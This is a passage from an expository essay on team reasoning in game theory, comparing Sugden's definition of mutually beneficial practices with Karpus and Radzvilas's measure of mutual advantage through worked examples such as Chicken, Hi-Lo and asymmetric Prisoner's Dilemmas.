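It isn't obvious how B could learn this about A. He will send if he endorses the schema, but he will also send if he is self-interested and expects her to return, so his sending doesn't show which is true. Sugden suggests that the players could get the expectations in P2 from past games, their own or those of others in the same population, but he doesn't similarly explain where the beliefs in P3 would come from. A has better evidence about B, because returning lowers her payoff by 3.

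In Gold and Sugden's argument, two strangers playing Hi-Lo can both arrive at Hi by reasoning alone. Sugden gives up this apparent benefit of team reasoning in his 2014 schema by making assurance a premise. A player concludes that she should choose Hi only if she already has reason to expect the other player to choose it, and that expectation has to come from outside the schema. Sugden accepts that Bacharach's explanation works well for Hi-Lo, where people can hardly disagree about what is best for the team, but he doubts that it works in many other games.

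### Bad practices and unequal ones

In Hi-Lo, matching on Hi and matching on Lo both give each player more than her maximin payoff of 0, so both are mutually beneficial practices. Karpus and Radzvilas point out that the definition therefore allows Pareto-inefficient outcomes, and that it gives a team no way to rank the joint actions that satisfy it. If two friends have always met at the less convenient of two places, and P3 is also true of them, both will go back there if they reason by the schema.

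The definition does exclude some inefficient equilibria. *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation* (Gold, 2014) describes the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they both go after it, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Hunting rabbits, like (Lo, Lo), is an equilibrium that is worse for both than the alternative, which here is hunting the stag together. But each hunter can be sure of a rabbit whatever the other does, so hunting rabbits gives her no more than her maximin payoff and fails the test. The maximin benchmark therefore excludes practices that give people only what they could have got without each other's help, but it doesn't exclude cooperation that achieves less than it could.

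All three matches in the Three-Project Game satisfy the definition, because each player's maximin payoff is 0. Two strangers who know only the payoffs would learn from the definition that they should agree on a project, but not which one. If two colleagues have settled into choosing Y (3, 10), and each has the assurance that the schema requires, both should choose Y again, even though the first player would get 6 from Z.

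The definition also sets no limit on how unequal the division may be. If we changed the Trust Game so that returning left A with 0.01 and B with 3.99, (send, return) would still be a mutually beneficial practice. Sugden recognizes that someone might want cooperation to involve a reasonably fair division. He suggests that minimum standards of fairness could be added to the definition, but he doesn't propose any. Such standards would presumably require a way to compare one player's gain with another's, which his definition doesn't need.

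Sugden defends this permissive definition by arguing that much real cooperation follows conventions that no one could derive by reasoning about what is best. Drivers, for example, have many informal conventions about who gives way to whom. Someone who has learned these conventions can easily see that everyone benefits from them, but she couldn't have worked them out by solving an optimization problem in traffic management. They also may not be the best possible conventions. Sugden concludes that people who want to cooperate effectively must be ready to play their part in practices that seem to them, and sometimes are, less than ideal.

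Sugden designed Condition 2 with this in mind. Imagine that a million drivers all follow one priority rule, which works well, and that traffic engineers discover another that would be slightly better for everyone. 999,999 of the drivers might do better by switching together, whatever the last driver did. If we measured their benefit against the best they could achieve by acting together, they would gain nothing from the last driver's participation in the existing rule, and the rule would not count as mutually beneficial. Under Condition 2, we instead take it as given that they follow the existing rule and check whether they are better off because the last driver follows it too.

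This is a good reason not to require that a practice be optimal before people do their part in it. A driver who acted alone on the engineers' better rule would be a danger to everyone. But a team may still need to rank practices. The million drivers could vote on whether to change the rule, and strangers facing the Three-Project Game have no convention to follow. In both cases people need to know which practice is better, and with Sugden's definition they can work out only which ones are good enough.

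### From 2011 to *The Community of Advantage*

*Mutual advantage, conventions and team reasoning* (Sugden, 2011) had sketched the idea three years earlier. In that sketch, a person motivated by mutual advantage does her part in a joint action when everyone gains relative to a non-cooperative default, the gains are divided reasonably fairly, and she has reason to expect the others to do their parts. Sugden called this a blueprint and left the default and the standard of fairness to be worked out. He compared the theorist to the neutral chair of a negotiation, who looks for an agreement that can satisfy each side, whereas a coach would tell the team how to achieve its aim.

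The 2011 sketch in effect used two defaults. For the Trust Game, Sugden used the outcome that self-interested players would reach. For a purchase from a baker, he had to use the absence of trade, because self-interested players would make the sale anyway. The maximin payoff works as the default in both cases. The 2014 definition also dropped the fairness condition, so the chair of the negotiation would now have to accept any deal from which each side gained something.

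In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden moved away from payoffs. The abstract of its tenth chapter, *Cooperative Intentions*, describes an analysis that builds on team reasoning but relies on people's opportunities instead of their preferences. Under the book's Principle of Mutual Benefit, people who have entered an interaction voluntarily should behave so that the other participants can get what people normally expect from such an interaction, as long as the others follow the principle too.

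Isoni and colleagues state this principle formally. Each person first chooses between entering an interaction and taking an outside option that doesn't depend on what anyone else decides. The interaction goes ahead only if everyone enters. A practice is now a way of carrying out the interaction that people in the population almost always follow, and that everyone knows they follow. The principle requires anyone who has entered to follow the practice as long as the others do.

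In their taxi example, drivers are normally courteous and passengers normally tip courteous drivers. A passenger who has taken a ride with a courteous driver ought to tip. She had no obligation to take the taxi, and she needn't tip a rude driver.

The outside option has replaced the maximin payoff, and the principle itself is stated without reference to benefit. Isoni and colleagues instead infer that people benefit because they chose to enter knowing what normally happens. They also say that the principle takes no account of the intentions behind people's behaviour, so it has no equivalent of P3. This makes it much easier to apply, since a driver doesn't have to know how his passenger reasons. But it also brings the principle close to the Simple Schema, which Sugden had rejected in 2014 because it didn't involve a joint intention. Voluntary entry may partly make up for this because, as Isoni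 and colleagues explain, a person who enters signals that she will very probably follow the practice and that she expects the other person to do so. They describe following the principle as a form of team reasoning.

Sugden's definition still sets no limit on inequality. Isoni and colleagues acknowledge that social norms can perpetuate arbitrary inequalities, but they think this matters less for a principle that binds people only in interactions they have chosen to enter. How well that choice protects someone depends on her alternatives. If they are very bad, she will agree to very bad terms, and the principle then requires her to keep to them.

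A similar problem arises when Sugden applies mutual benefit to a whole society. In *Behavioural Politics*, Guala (2020) explains that Sugden measures each person's gain against the status quo, so everyone should be able to expect the market to make her better off than she is now. Guala imagines a factory worker, Jack, who earns about 20,000 euros a year until his employer moves production to Romania. Unemployment benefit makes Jack better off than he would be with no income, but he is likely to compare it with his old wage, and by that standard he has lost. Guala thinks a theory that takes people as they are can't ignore this comparison, and that the compensation Jack gets will depend partly on his bargaining power.

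Sugden does not think a fair starting point is available. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, he repeats the book's claim that markets cannot be fair, because everyone can have a wide range of opportunities only if each person's opportunities may shrink because of how others use theirs. He also says that a core idea of the liberal tradition the book defends is that each individual should judge what counts as his own benefit. Jack might reply that he can't judge whether he has benefited unless he also has a say in where the measurement starts.

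## Karpus and Radzvilas's measure of mutual advantage

A team that uses Sugden's definition can tell which joint actions benefit everyone, but not which of them is best. Jurgis Karpus and Mantas Radzvilas kept his idea that every member should gain and looked for a way to rank the gains. They first proposed a function based on ranks in *Team Reasoning and a Rank-Based Function of Team's Interests* (2014), then replaced it in their 2017 paper with a measure that also uses the sizes of each player's payoffs.

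### From payoffs to a ranking

To apply the measure, we need two numbers for each player. One is her reference point, r, the payoff from which we measure her gains. The other is b, the payoff she gets from the outcome she likes best in the whole game. We can then rank the joint actions as follows:

1. Work out each player's advantage from a joint action s, which is (u(s) − r) / (b − r), where u(s) is her payoff from s. It is 0 at her reference point and 1 at her best outcome.
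2. Find the smallest advantage that any player gets from s. This is the mutual advantage of s.
3. Discard any joint action that gives some player less than her maximin payoff.
4. Choose whichever remaining joint action has the largest mutual advantage.

In symbols, with a subscript i for each player and mᵢ for her maximin payoff, the team maximises

minᵢ [(uᵢ(s) − rᵢ) / (bᵢ − rᵢ)], subject to uᵢ(s) ≥ mᵢ for every player i.

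Karpus and Radzvilas multiply the advantages by 100 to avoid decimals. Suppose two players' reference points are both 0 and their best payoffs are both 100. An outcome with payoffs of 30 and 20 has a mutual advantage of 20, because the first player's other 10 units are an advantage only to her.

In the Three-Project Game, each player's worst payoff is 0 and best payoff is 10. If we measure from 0, we get this ranking:

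| | Player 1's advantage | Player 2's advantage | Mutual advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (10, 4) | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Y (3, 10) | 30 | 100 | 30 |
| Z (6, 6) | 60 | 60 | **60** |

Sugden's definition accepts all three projects, but two strangers can use Karpus and Radzvilas's measure to work out that they should both pick Z. The measure also distinguishes the two equilibria of Hi-Lo, because matching on Hi has a mutual advantage of 100 and matching on Lo has one of 50.

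The ranking doesn't depend on the zero point or unit of a player's payoffs, because both cancel out of the fraction. The formula still treats a given percentage of one player's range as equal to the same percentage of another's, as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does in bargaining theory.

### The Chicken game

Two drivers meet at a narrow bridge. Player 1 can go first (Up) or give way (Down), and Player 2 can give way (Left) or go first (Right). The payoffs come from Karpus and Radzvilas's version of the Chicken game, and the bridge is only an illustration.

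| | Player 2 chooses Left | Player 2 chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses Up | 10, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses Down | 4, 4 | 1, 10 |

If one driver goes first and the other gives way, neither would gain by switching alone, so (Up, Left) and (Down, Right) are both Nash equilibria. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each driver goes first with probability 6/7 and gets only 10/7 on average.

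Karpus and Radzvilas measure each player's advantage from a reference point, his worst *rationalizable* payoff. An action is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about what the other player will do, and that belief doesn't require the other player to act irrationally. In a two-player game, we can find the rationalizable actions by removing any action that is strictly worse than another whatever the other player does, and repeating this until no more can be removed. In Chicken no action can be removed, so each player's reference point is 0, the payoff when both go first, and his best payoff is 10. The reference point is lower than the maximin payoff of 1, which either player can guarantee by giving way.

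| | Player 1's advantage | Player 2's advantage | Mutual advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Down, Left) | 40 | 40 | **40** |
| (Up, Left) | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| (Down, Right) | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| (Up, Right) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the players can't randomise, they should both give way. Sugden's definition gives the same answer, because (Down, Left) is the only joint action that gives both players more than 1. The sum of the payoffs is 11 in either equilibrium and 8 when both give way, so a team that maximised the sum would want one driver to go first but wouldn't know which.

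The players can do slightly better by randomising. Suppose that each goes first with probability *x*, independently of the other. Player 1's expected payoff has three parts:

- 10*x*(1 − *x*), from the cases in which she goes first and he gives way
- 4(1 − *x*)², from the cases in which both give way
- *x*(1 − *x*), from the cases in which she gives way and he goes first

These add up to 4 + 3*x* − 7*x*², and Player 2's expected payoff is the same. Both payoffs are highest, at about 4.32, when *x* is 3/14, so the mutual advantage rises from 40 to about 43. The players would not do better by using different probabilities from each other. Whoever went first less often would have the lower expected payoff, and could gain if the other player went first less often too.

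When *x* is 3/14, both players give way about 62 per cent of the time, and both go first, getting 0 each, a little under 5 per cent of the time. Each player has about a one-in-five chance of getting 1 or 0, but her average payoff rises by about a third of a unit. The advantage is mutual only on average, before the players know how their random choices will turn out. Theorists disagree about whether mixed strategies make sense in a game played only once, and Karpus and Radzvilas present their measure both with and without them.

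Neither solution is an equilibrium. If Player 1 expects Player 2 to choose Left, she can get 10 instead of 4 by going first. But a player who gives way gets at least 1, even if the other player takes advantage of her. In the mixed solution, she loses this guarantee whenever chance determines that she goes first.

### Three places to measure from

The formula works with any reference point below a player's best payoff. Karpus and Radzvilas consider three:

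- the worst payoff the player could get anywhere in the game
- the worst payoff she could get if everyone's actions were rationalizable
- her maximin payoff

The simplest reference point is the worst payoff in the game, since the players could together bring about any outcome. But some outcomes would never occur if the players reasoned as individuals, and it seems odd for these to affect what counts as a gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the worst payoff is 0. If we measure from there, mutual defection has a mutual advantage of 33, although it is what the players would get without team reasoning. The second reference point considers only rationalizable outcomes. Mutual defection is the only one in this game, so we measure from 1. Mutual defection then scores 0 and mutual cooperation scores 50.

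Karpus and Radzvilas give two reasons for using best-response reasoning to set the benchmark, even though the people it is meant for are reasoning in another way. People may begin by reasoning as individuals and judge everything else against the results they could expect from that. Alternatively, a reference point may be individualistic by nature, because it marks the level below which a player would not regard an outcome as advantageous to her.

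The first defence relies on a tentative account of when people team reason. Individual reasoning doesn't give a definite answer in Hi-Lo or Chicken, so players who start with it have a reason to ask what would be mutually advantageous. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it gives a definite but inefficient answer. If the inefficiency prompts players to think as a team, they have two definite answers that conflict. Karpus and Radzvilas think this fits the finding that about half of people cooperate. Karpus and Radzvilas also consider people who start with team reasoning and move to individual reasoning when they see that they could gain by deviating. Those people have less reason to use rationalizable payoffs as a benchmark, unless they alternate between the two kinds of reasoning and compare the results.

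The third reference point, the maximin payoff, is closest to Sugden's definition. Using it makes the separate constraint unnecessary, because any joint action that gives someone less than her maximin payoff has a negative mutual advantage. Karpus and Radzvilas nevertheless prefer the second reference point for their examples, partly because of a game they call High Maximin.

| | Player 2 chooses Left | Player 2 chooses Right |
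|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses Up | 10, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses Down | 9, 0 | 9, 10 |

Player 1 can guarantee 9 by choosing Down, but Player 2 can't guarantee more than 0 with a single action. (Up, Left) and (Down, Right) are equilibria, and all four outcomes are rationalizable, so the first two reference points are 0 for each player.

| Reference point | Player 1's | Player 2's | Mutual advantage of (10, 1) | Mutual advantage of (9, 10) |
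|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst payoff in the game | 0 | 0 | 10 | **90** |
| Worst rationalizable payoff | 0 | 0 | 10 | **90** |
| Maximin payoff | 9 | 0 | **10** | 0 |

When advantage is measured from 0, (9, 10) gives Player 1 an advantage of 90 and Player 2 an advantage of 100, whereas (10, 1) gives Player 2 an advantage of only 10. When Player 1's advantage is measured from her maximin payoff of 9, her range runs only from 9 to 10. Down gives her 9, which is then no advantage, so the team chooses (10, 1), even though Player 2 would get nine units more from (9, 10). If the players can randomise, Player 2 can guarantee himself 10/11 on average. His payoff of 1 is barely above that, so the mutual advantage of (10, 1) falls from 10 to 1, but the team still chooses it.

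Most people would probably find (9, 10) the more sensible outcome. Karpus and Radzvilas treat the game as evidence that a player's maximin payoff can be mutually advantageous if it is close to the best she could get.

But it is hard to say what Player 1 gains from the team. She can get 9 by choosing Down, whatever Player 2 does. If he expects her to choose Down, he will choose Right out of self-interest. The team's goal affects her only by giving her a reason not to try for 10, and Player 2 gets the benefit. A team that maximises the sum would reason similarly and also choose (9, 10), because the total is 19 rather than 11.

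Sugden's criterion rules out (9, 10), because Player 1 gets exactly her maximin payoff. The only practice that qualifies is (10, 1), which gives both players more than their maximin payoffs of 9 and 0. Karpus and Radzvilas say they impose their constraint for much the same reason as Sugden, but they require only that nobody gets *less* than her maximin payoff. If they had required everyone to get more, the team would have had to choose (10, 1) whichever reference point it used. So a team using their measure can choose a joint action that Sugden's definition rules out.

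The difference is even clearer in Sugden's Confidence Game, which has no mutually beneficial practice. The game pays (0, 0) if A holds and either (2, −2) or (−5, 0) if he sends. If we measure from the worst payoffs in the game, −5 for A and −2 for B, then when A holds he gets 5/7 of his maximum advantage and B gets all of hers, so not interacting has a mutual advantage of 71. Both players have avoided something worse, but they didn't cooperate to do so. If we measure from the maximin payoffs instead, B's reference point equals her best payoff, so the team has nothing to aim at.

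Neither reference point is satisfactory in every case. With a low one, an outcome may count as a mutual gain even if a player could have done as well without anyone's help. The maximin payoff avoids this, but with it a small loss to a player who is already near her best outcome can count for more than a large gain to someone else.

### Efficiency and ties

If every player prefers one outcome to another, the preferred outcome gives each of them a larger advantage, so the smallest advantage is larger too. The team therefore never chooses an outcome when there is another that everyone prefers. This property, called weak Pareto efficiency, is why the measure rules out matching on Lo, which Sugden's definition does not.

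But if only some players prefer the better outcome and the rest are indifferent, the smallest advantage may stay the same. A game in Radzvilas's (2016) doctoral thesis, *Strategic Interdependence, Hypothetical Bargaining, and Mutual Advantage in Non-Cooperative Games*, is an example. Two players can match in three ways, which pay (10, 8), (8, 10) and (8, 9), and they each get 0 if they don't match. Each player's best payoff is 10, so every match has a mutual advantage of 80. But (8, 10) is better than (8, 9) for Player 2 and no worse for Player 1, so a Paretian team must rank it higher, while this measure ranks the two equally.

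The measure therefore fails the condition that Bacharach thought any team payoff function should satisfy. It also fails in High Maximin if Player 2 can randomise. When Player 1 chooses Down, she has an advantage of 90 whatever Player 2 does, so the team is indifferent to his choosing Left up to one time in ten, even though this can lower his expected payoff from 10 to 9. Karpus and Radzvilas point out that this doesn't hinder coordination, because Player 1's action is settled and only Player 2 still has a choice to make.

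We could repair the measure with a tie-break. When two joint actions give the same smallest advantage, the team could compare the next smallest, and so on. In Radzvilas's game, (8, 9) would then rank below the other two. But (10, 8) and (8, 10) would still tie, and each player would prefer a different one. If they had to choose without talking, they might find it easier to coordinate on (8, 9), because the other two differ only in which player gets 10 and which gets 8.

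### When there is no goal

If a player gets the same payoff in every outcome, her reference point equals her best payoff, so b − r is 0 and her advantage is undefined. Karpus and Radzvilas conclude that nothing can be advantageous to her, and so nothing can be mutually advantageous to a team that includes her. Suppose a team consists of two people playing Hi-Lo and a third who gets 5 whatever happens. The team then has no goal, even though the two players want the same outcome and the third is indifferent.

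Sugden's definition has the same consequence, because the third person never gets more than the 5 she can guarantee herself. If the team maximised the sum, her payoff would add 5 to every total, so it would not affect the choice.

The other two can still form their own team and predict what the third will do. Radzvilas adds that they may not be able to ignore her, because her actions could affect which outcomes they can reach. This solution seems reasonable if a team consists of people who want something from the interaction, but it is less attractive if the members can't choose who belongs to the team.

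A player who is almost indifferent raises a harder problem. Suppose that the third person gets 5.01 if the others match on Lo and 5 otherwise. Her advantage is then 100 when they match on Lo and 0 when they match on Hi. The team's mutual advantage is therefore 50 on Lo and 0 on Hi, so she changes its choice from Hi to Lo. If she got exactly 5 everywhere, the team would have no goal, but the extra 0.01 in effect gives her a veto. Karpus and Radzvilas could reply that 0.01 is small only compared with the other players' payoffs, and they designed the measure for cases in which such comparisons mean nothing. But the result is hard to accept when people do know that one member has little at stake.

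The measure also requires every player to have a best payoff, which is always the case when the number of players and actions is finite. If several firms are competing to hire someone and can offer any salary, however high, she has no best payoff and we can't calculate her advantage. Even if her payoff has an upper limit, offers might approach it without ever reaching it. Karpus and Radzvilas suggest using an approximate value in such cases.

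### Two best ways to match

Several joint actions can share the largest mutual advantage. Karpus and Radzvilas illustrate the problem with an expanded version of Hi-Lo.

| | Hi 1 | Hi 2 | Lo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi 1 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Hi 2 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Lo | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 9, 9 |

Matching on Hi 1 and matching on Hi 2 each have a mutual advantage of 100, and matching on Lo has 90. Suppose that the players can't communicate and that nothing distinguishes the two Hi options. If each player picks one of them at random, they will match half the time and get 5 on average. They would do better if both chose Lo, the only match that pays 9, because they would get 9 for certain.

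Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues, and later Marco Faillo, Alessandra Smerilli and Sugden, suggested that the team's goal should account for the chance that the players fail to match. Karpus and Radzvilas show how to build this risk into their measure. When several outcomes are indistinguishable and the players have nothing else to help them coordinate, we divide the mutual advantage of each by the number of such outcomes. The two Hi matches then score 50 each, so the team chooses Lo.

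In this game the division gives the right answer because players who fail to match get 0, which is also their reference point. It doesn't account correctly for failed matches in every game. In a second version, a player who chooses Hi 2 gets 8 if the other chooses Hi 1, while the other still gets 0. If both players picked one of the two Hi options at random, they would each get 7 on average, which is an advantage of 70, but dividing by two would still give 50. A team that wants to allow for failed matches would do better to calculate the expected payoffs directly.

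Karpus and Radzvilas point out that the 8 in this second version gives the players a clue without changing the payoffs from a successful match. It makes Hi 2 safer than Hi 1, which can help both players settle on Hi 2 and get 10. A third version keeps the original payoffs but puts a star next to the outcome in which both choose Hi 1. A player might choose the starred option, the Hi option without a star, or Lo because its payoff is unique. She should use the clue she expects the other player to notice and follow, which may depend on their culture and past experience.

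They therefore prefer to separate the question of which outcomes are the most mutually advantageous from the question of how the players can coordinate on one of them. Answering the first can help with the second. If the players first look for clues that distinguish between Hi 1 and Hi 2, they may find a way to get 10 each. If the discount were built into the goal, they might settle for 9 without looking for those clues.

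This is a good reason not to put every aid to coordination into the formula. But players who have looked for a clue and found none still need to decide what to do. They can't deliberately match on Hi 1, because they can't tell it from Hi 2. Their choice is between picking a Hi option at random, which gives each player 5 on average, and choosing Lo, which gives each player 9. To see that Lo is better for both of them, they only need to count the options they can tell apart.

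### Radzvilas's doubts and a later defence

Chapter 2 of Radzvilas's thesis grew out of his work with Karpus. It presents the same formula and adds two criticisms that he thinks apply to team reasoning more generally.

One question is whether team reasoning changes what motivates the players. In Chicken, a player who gives way when she expects the other to do so gets 4 when she could have had 10. Binmore's argument about the Prisoner's Dilemma implies that she doesn't value the outcomes as the table shows. Radzvilas accepts that team reasoning may involve a hidden change in how players value outcomes, though Hi-Lo shows that we can't represent it by simply replacing the payoffs. He gives the game with payoffs of (10, 8), (8, 10) and (8, 9) as another sign of this change. As individuals, the players disagree about which match is best, but if they care only about mutual advantage, they should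 be indifferent between all three.

This is a more serious problem for Karpus and Radzvilas than for Sugden. They assume that the payoffs represent the players' true motivations, whereas Sugden takes payoffs to represent only the players' interests. Karpus and Radzvilas therefore have to explain why a player would act against their own motivations.

The second criticism concerns Bacharach's suggestion that team reasoning evolved because groups whose members could coordinate efficiently did better than groups that couldn't. Radzvilas replies that a population can't be evolutionarily stable if its members play joint actions that are not Nash equilibria, because people who reasoned as individuals could exploit them and spread. In Chicken, for instance, an individual reasoner who goes first against a team reasoner who gives way gets 10, while another team reasoner in her place would get 4. The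 objection doesn't affect Hi-Lo, where the team's choice is an equilibrium. It also challenges only an account of where team reasoning came from, so people could still have good reasons to use it.

In the rest of the thesis, Radzvilas develops an alternative from the theory of hypothetical bargaining, which Jennifer Misyak and Nick Chater introduced in 2014. Each player asks what the players would agree to if they could negotiate, and then does her part. She remains self-interested, so she considers only agreements that nobody could gain by breaking. When the players can't communicate, Radzvilas takes these to be the Nash equilibria. His bargainers therefore couldn't agree on (4, 4) in Chicken or on mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although the measure of mutual advantage selects both.

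Radzvilas chooses between equilibria by comparing what each player gives up relative to the best she could have had, and looking for a balance. Suppose three equilibria have payoffs of (10, 9), (9, 9) and (9, 10). The measure gives all three 90 if both reference points are 0. He argues that at (10, 9) or (9, 10) one player could complain that the agreement had put the other's interests first, whereas at (9, 9) neither could. But moving from (9, 9) to (10, 9) would benefit Player 1 without harming Player 2. An impartial team would have a good reason to make that move, so balancing the players' losses in this way sacrifices efficiency.

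In *Team reasoning without a hive mind*, Radzvilas and Karpus (2021) again defend team reasoning. They believe economists have neglected it partly because it seems to abandon ontological individualism, roughly the view that a group is nothing more than its individual members and the relations between them. They think team reasoning is compatible with this view, and that some branches of orthodox game theory already implicitly use the principles that cause the worry. They also argue against treating team reasoning as a transformation of the players' payoffs, the kind of change Radzvilas had worried about in his thesis.

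Their measure fits this individualist view well. The team's ranking comes entirely from its members' payoffs and reference points, and each member can work it out for herself, so the team doesn't need a group mind with wishes of its own. A team that maximises the sum of its members' payoffs doesn't need one either, so this kind of individualism gives no reason to prefer mutual advantage to the total.

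## Games in which the definitions choose different joint actions

The choice between the two definitions matters only in games where they lead a team to different joint actions. In many games they don't.

### When the definitions agree

If one outcome is best for every player, as (Hi, Hi) is in Hi-Lo, no other outcome has a larger total payoff. Each player's advantage is 100, so the mutual advantage is also 100, the maximum. The outcome also normally gives each player more than her maximin payoff and so satisfies Sugden's criterion, though other outcomes may satisfy it too.

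The exceptions are games in which players have little or nothing to gain from acting as a team. If one player is indifferent between all outcomes, a team using Karpus and Radzvilas's measure has no goal. The same can happen when individual reasoning already leads everyone to the best outcome. Suppose that each player gets 3 if both choose A, 2 if only she does, 1 if only the other does, and 0 if neither does. A is always the better choice, so (A, A) is the only rationalizable outcome. Each player's worst rationalizable payoff is therefore also her best possible payoff, so she has nothing to gain relative to it. A team that maximises the total would still choose (A, A), which also meets Sugden's criterion because 3 is more than the 2 that each player can guarantee herself.

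Sugden's criterion can exclude an outcome that is best for every player, because it requires each player to get strictly more than her maximin payoff. Suppose Row gets 5 from taking the train whatever Column does, and Column gets 5 only if he travels with her. Going together is best for both, but it gives Row no more than her maximin payoff, so it isn't a mutually beneficial practice. With three or more players, Sugden's second condition can also exclude an outcome that is best for everyone if one player contributes nothing to it.

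The definitions can agree even if no outcome is best for everyone. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, each player most prefers to defect while the other cooperates, yet (C, C) has both the largest total payoff and the largest mutual advantage. Karpus and Gold state that, for (C, C) to have the largest total, its average payoff must be higher than that of any other outcome. In a symmetric game, this means that mutual cooperation must give each player more than the average of a lone defector's and a lone cooperator's payoffs. With the usual payoffs, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, and that average is 1.5.

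*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) examines games in which the players' interests conflict more directly. It calls a game a bargaining problem if it has several Pareto-efficient equilibria and the players disagree about which is best. Its simplest example is Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to go to the same concert but prefer different composers. The payoffs are (3, 2) if both choose Bach, (2, 3) if both choose Stravinsky, and (0, 0) if they go to different concerts. Both concerts have a total of 5 and, measured from 0, a mutual advantage of 67, so both definitions rate them equally and neither can be used to choose between them.

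The definitions can agree even when the game is asymmetric. Stastny and colleagues give an example with two equilibria, which pay (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second player gets one unit more in the second equilibrium, but both definitions choose the first. Its total is 25 against 12, and its mutual advantage, measured from 0, is 91 against 7. The definitions conflict only when the outcome with the largest total leaves someone with a small advantage and another outcome gives everyone a larger advantage than that.

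### An asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma

Karpus and Radzvilas make the two definitions conflict by changing one payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Row gets 5 instead of 3 when she defects and Column cooperates.

| | Column chooses C | Column chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row chooses D | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The change affects what a team would choose, but not how individual reasoners would play. Each player still does better by defecting whatever the other does, and both still prefer (C, C) to (D, D). Each player's maximin payoff and worst rationalizable payoff are 1, so we measure advantage from 1.

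| | Total | Row's advantage | Column's advantage | Mutual advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (C, C) | 4 | 25 | 50 | **25** |
| (D, C) | **5** | 100 | −50 | −50 |
| (C, D) | 3 | −25 | 100 | −25 |
| (D, D) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A team that maximises the total payoff chooses (D, C). If Column cooperates, Row gains 3 by defecting and Column loses 2, so the total rises by 1. A team that maximises mutual advantage chooses (C, C), which is also the only outcome that satisfies Sugden's criterion. Both teams would choose (C, C) if Row got less than 4 from defecting alone, because her gain would then be smaller than Column's loss.

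In Sugden's Trust Game, once A has sent, the total payoff is 4 whether B returns (2, 2) or keeps (−1, 5), so a team that maximises the total is indifferent between the two. If B got even slightly more than 5 by keeping, that team would want her to keep. A team that maximises mutual advantage wants her to return, at least if the players don't randomise.

### What changes if the players can randomise

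If each player has to choose a single action, Karpus and Radzvilas's measure selects (C, C) in every version of the Prisoner's Dilemma they discuss, as they say and as Karpus and Gold repeat. But Karpus and Radzvilas also apply the measure to mixed strategies, and then it does not select (C, C) in the asymmetric game.

Suppose Column always cooperates, while Row cooperates with probability 6/7 and otherwise defects. Row's expected payoff is 17/7, or about 2.43, and Column's is 12/7, or about 1.71. Each player's advantage is 35.7, so the mutual advantage is also 35.7, compared with 25 for (C, C). No other pair of probabilities gives a higher mutual advantage.

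Row's payoff of 2 from (C, C) is only a quarter of the way from 1 to her best payoff of 5, while the same payoff takes Column halfway from 1 to 3. Mutual advantage depends on the smaller of the two players' advantages, so the team can raise it by letting Row defect occasionally, up to the point where the advantages are equal. Row then defects one time in seven, which leaves Column with 0 on those occasions and a lower average payoff than if both always cooperated. Karpus and Radzvilas criticise the outcome in which Column gets 0 when maximising the total payoff selects it every time.

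The argument applies to any Prisoner's Dilemma in which (C, C) gives the players unequal advantages. If the player with the smaller advantage defects with a small enough probability, her advantage rises and her partner's remains above it. A team that can randomise will therefore choose (C, C) only if both players get the same advantage from it.

There must also be no way for both players to do better than (C, C) by randomising separately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, they can do so only if the product of what each would gain by defecting against a cooperator is greater than the product of what each would lose if only the other defected. In the asymmetric game, the gains are 3 and 1 and the losses are 2 and 2, so the products are 3 and 4. The game therefore meets this condition but not the requirement of equal advantages. The original symmetric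 game meets both, so Karpus and Radzvilas's result holds there.

When players can randomise, maximising mutual advantage can make payoffs less equal than maximising the total does. Suppose that Row gets 3.5 from defecting alone, instead of 5. (C, C) then has the largest total, so a team that maximises the total has both players always cooperate. But (C, C) gives Row an advantage of 40 and Column one of 50. A team that maximises mutual advantage therefore has Row defect one time in sixteen, which raises the smaller advantage to about 44. This lowers the expected total from 4 to about 3.97 and makes the payoffs less equal. The mutual-advantage definition therefore does not always protect the player whom the aggregate definition would sacrifice.

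### The Three-Project Game

In the Three-Project Game, where both players get 0 unless they pick the same project, the definitions give these results:

| | Payoffs | Total | Mutual advantage | Does Sugden's criterion admit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 4 | **14** | 40 | Yes |
| Y | 3, 10 | 13 | 30 | Yes |
| Z | 6, 6 | 12 | **60** | Yes |

Project Z has the smallest total of the three but the largest mutual advantage. Whether the two definitions lead to different choices depends on how much Z pays each player. If it paid each less than 4, teams using either definition would choose X. If it paid each more than 7, they would choose Z. Between 4 and 7, a team that maximises the total would choose X, and one that maximises mutual advantage would choose Z.

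Z still has the largest mutual advantage if each player can randomise separately, whereas in the asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma separate randomising changes the answer. If the players mix between projects, they sometimes pick different ones and get nothing, and they lose more from this than they could gain by balancing their advantages.

A rule that favours equal outcomes can give a different answer from Karpus and Radzvilas's measure. Stastny and colleagues also use an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, where the payoffs are (4, 1) for Bach and (2, 2) for Stravinsky. Bach has the larger total, while Stravinsky has the higher minimum payoff. Measured from 0, both have a mutual advantage of 50, because Bach gives the second player 1 out of a possible 2 and Stravinsky gives the first player 2 out of a possible 4. A team using the measure would therefore be indifferent between them.

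### When partners use different definitions

So far, both members of the team have used the same definition. The next table shows what happens when their definitions may differ. We assume that neither player knows the other's definition, each expects the other to share her own, and neither randomises.

| First player or Row maximises | Second player or Column maximises | Three-Project Game | Asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma |
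|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Total | X and X: 10, 4 | D and C: 5, 0 |
| Mutual advantage | Mutual advantage | Z and Z: 6, 6 | C and C: 2, 2 |
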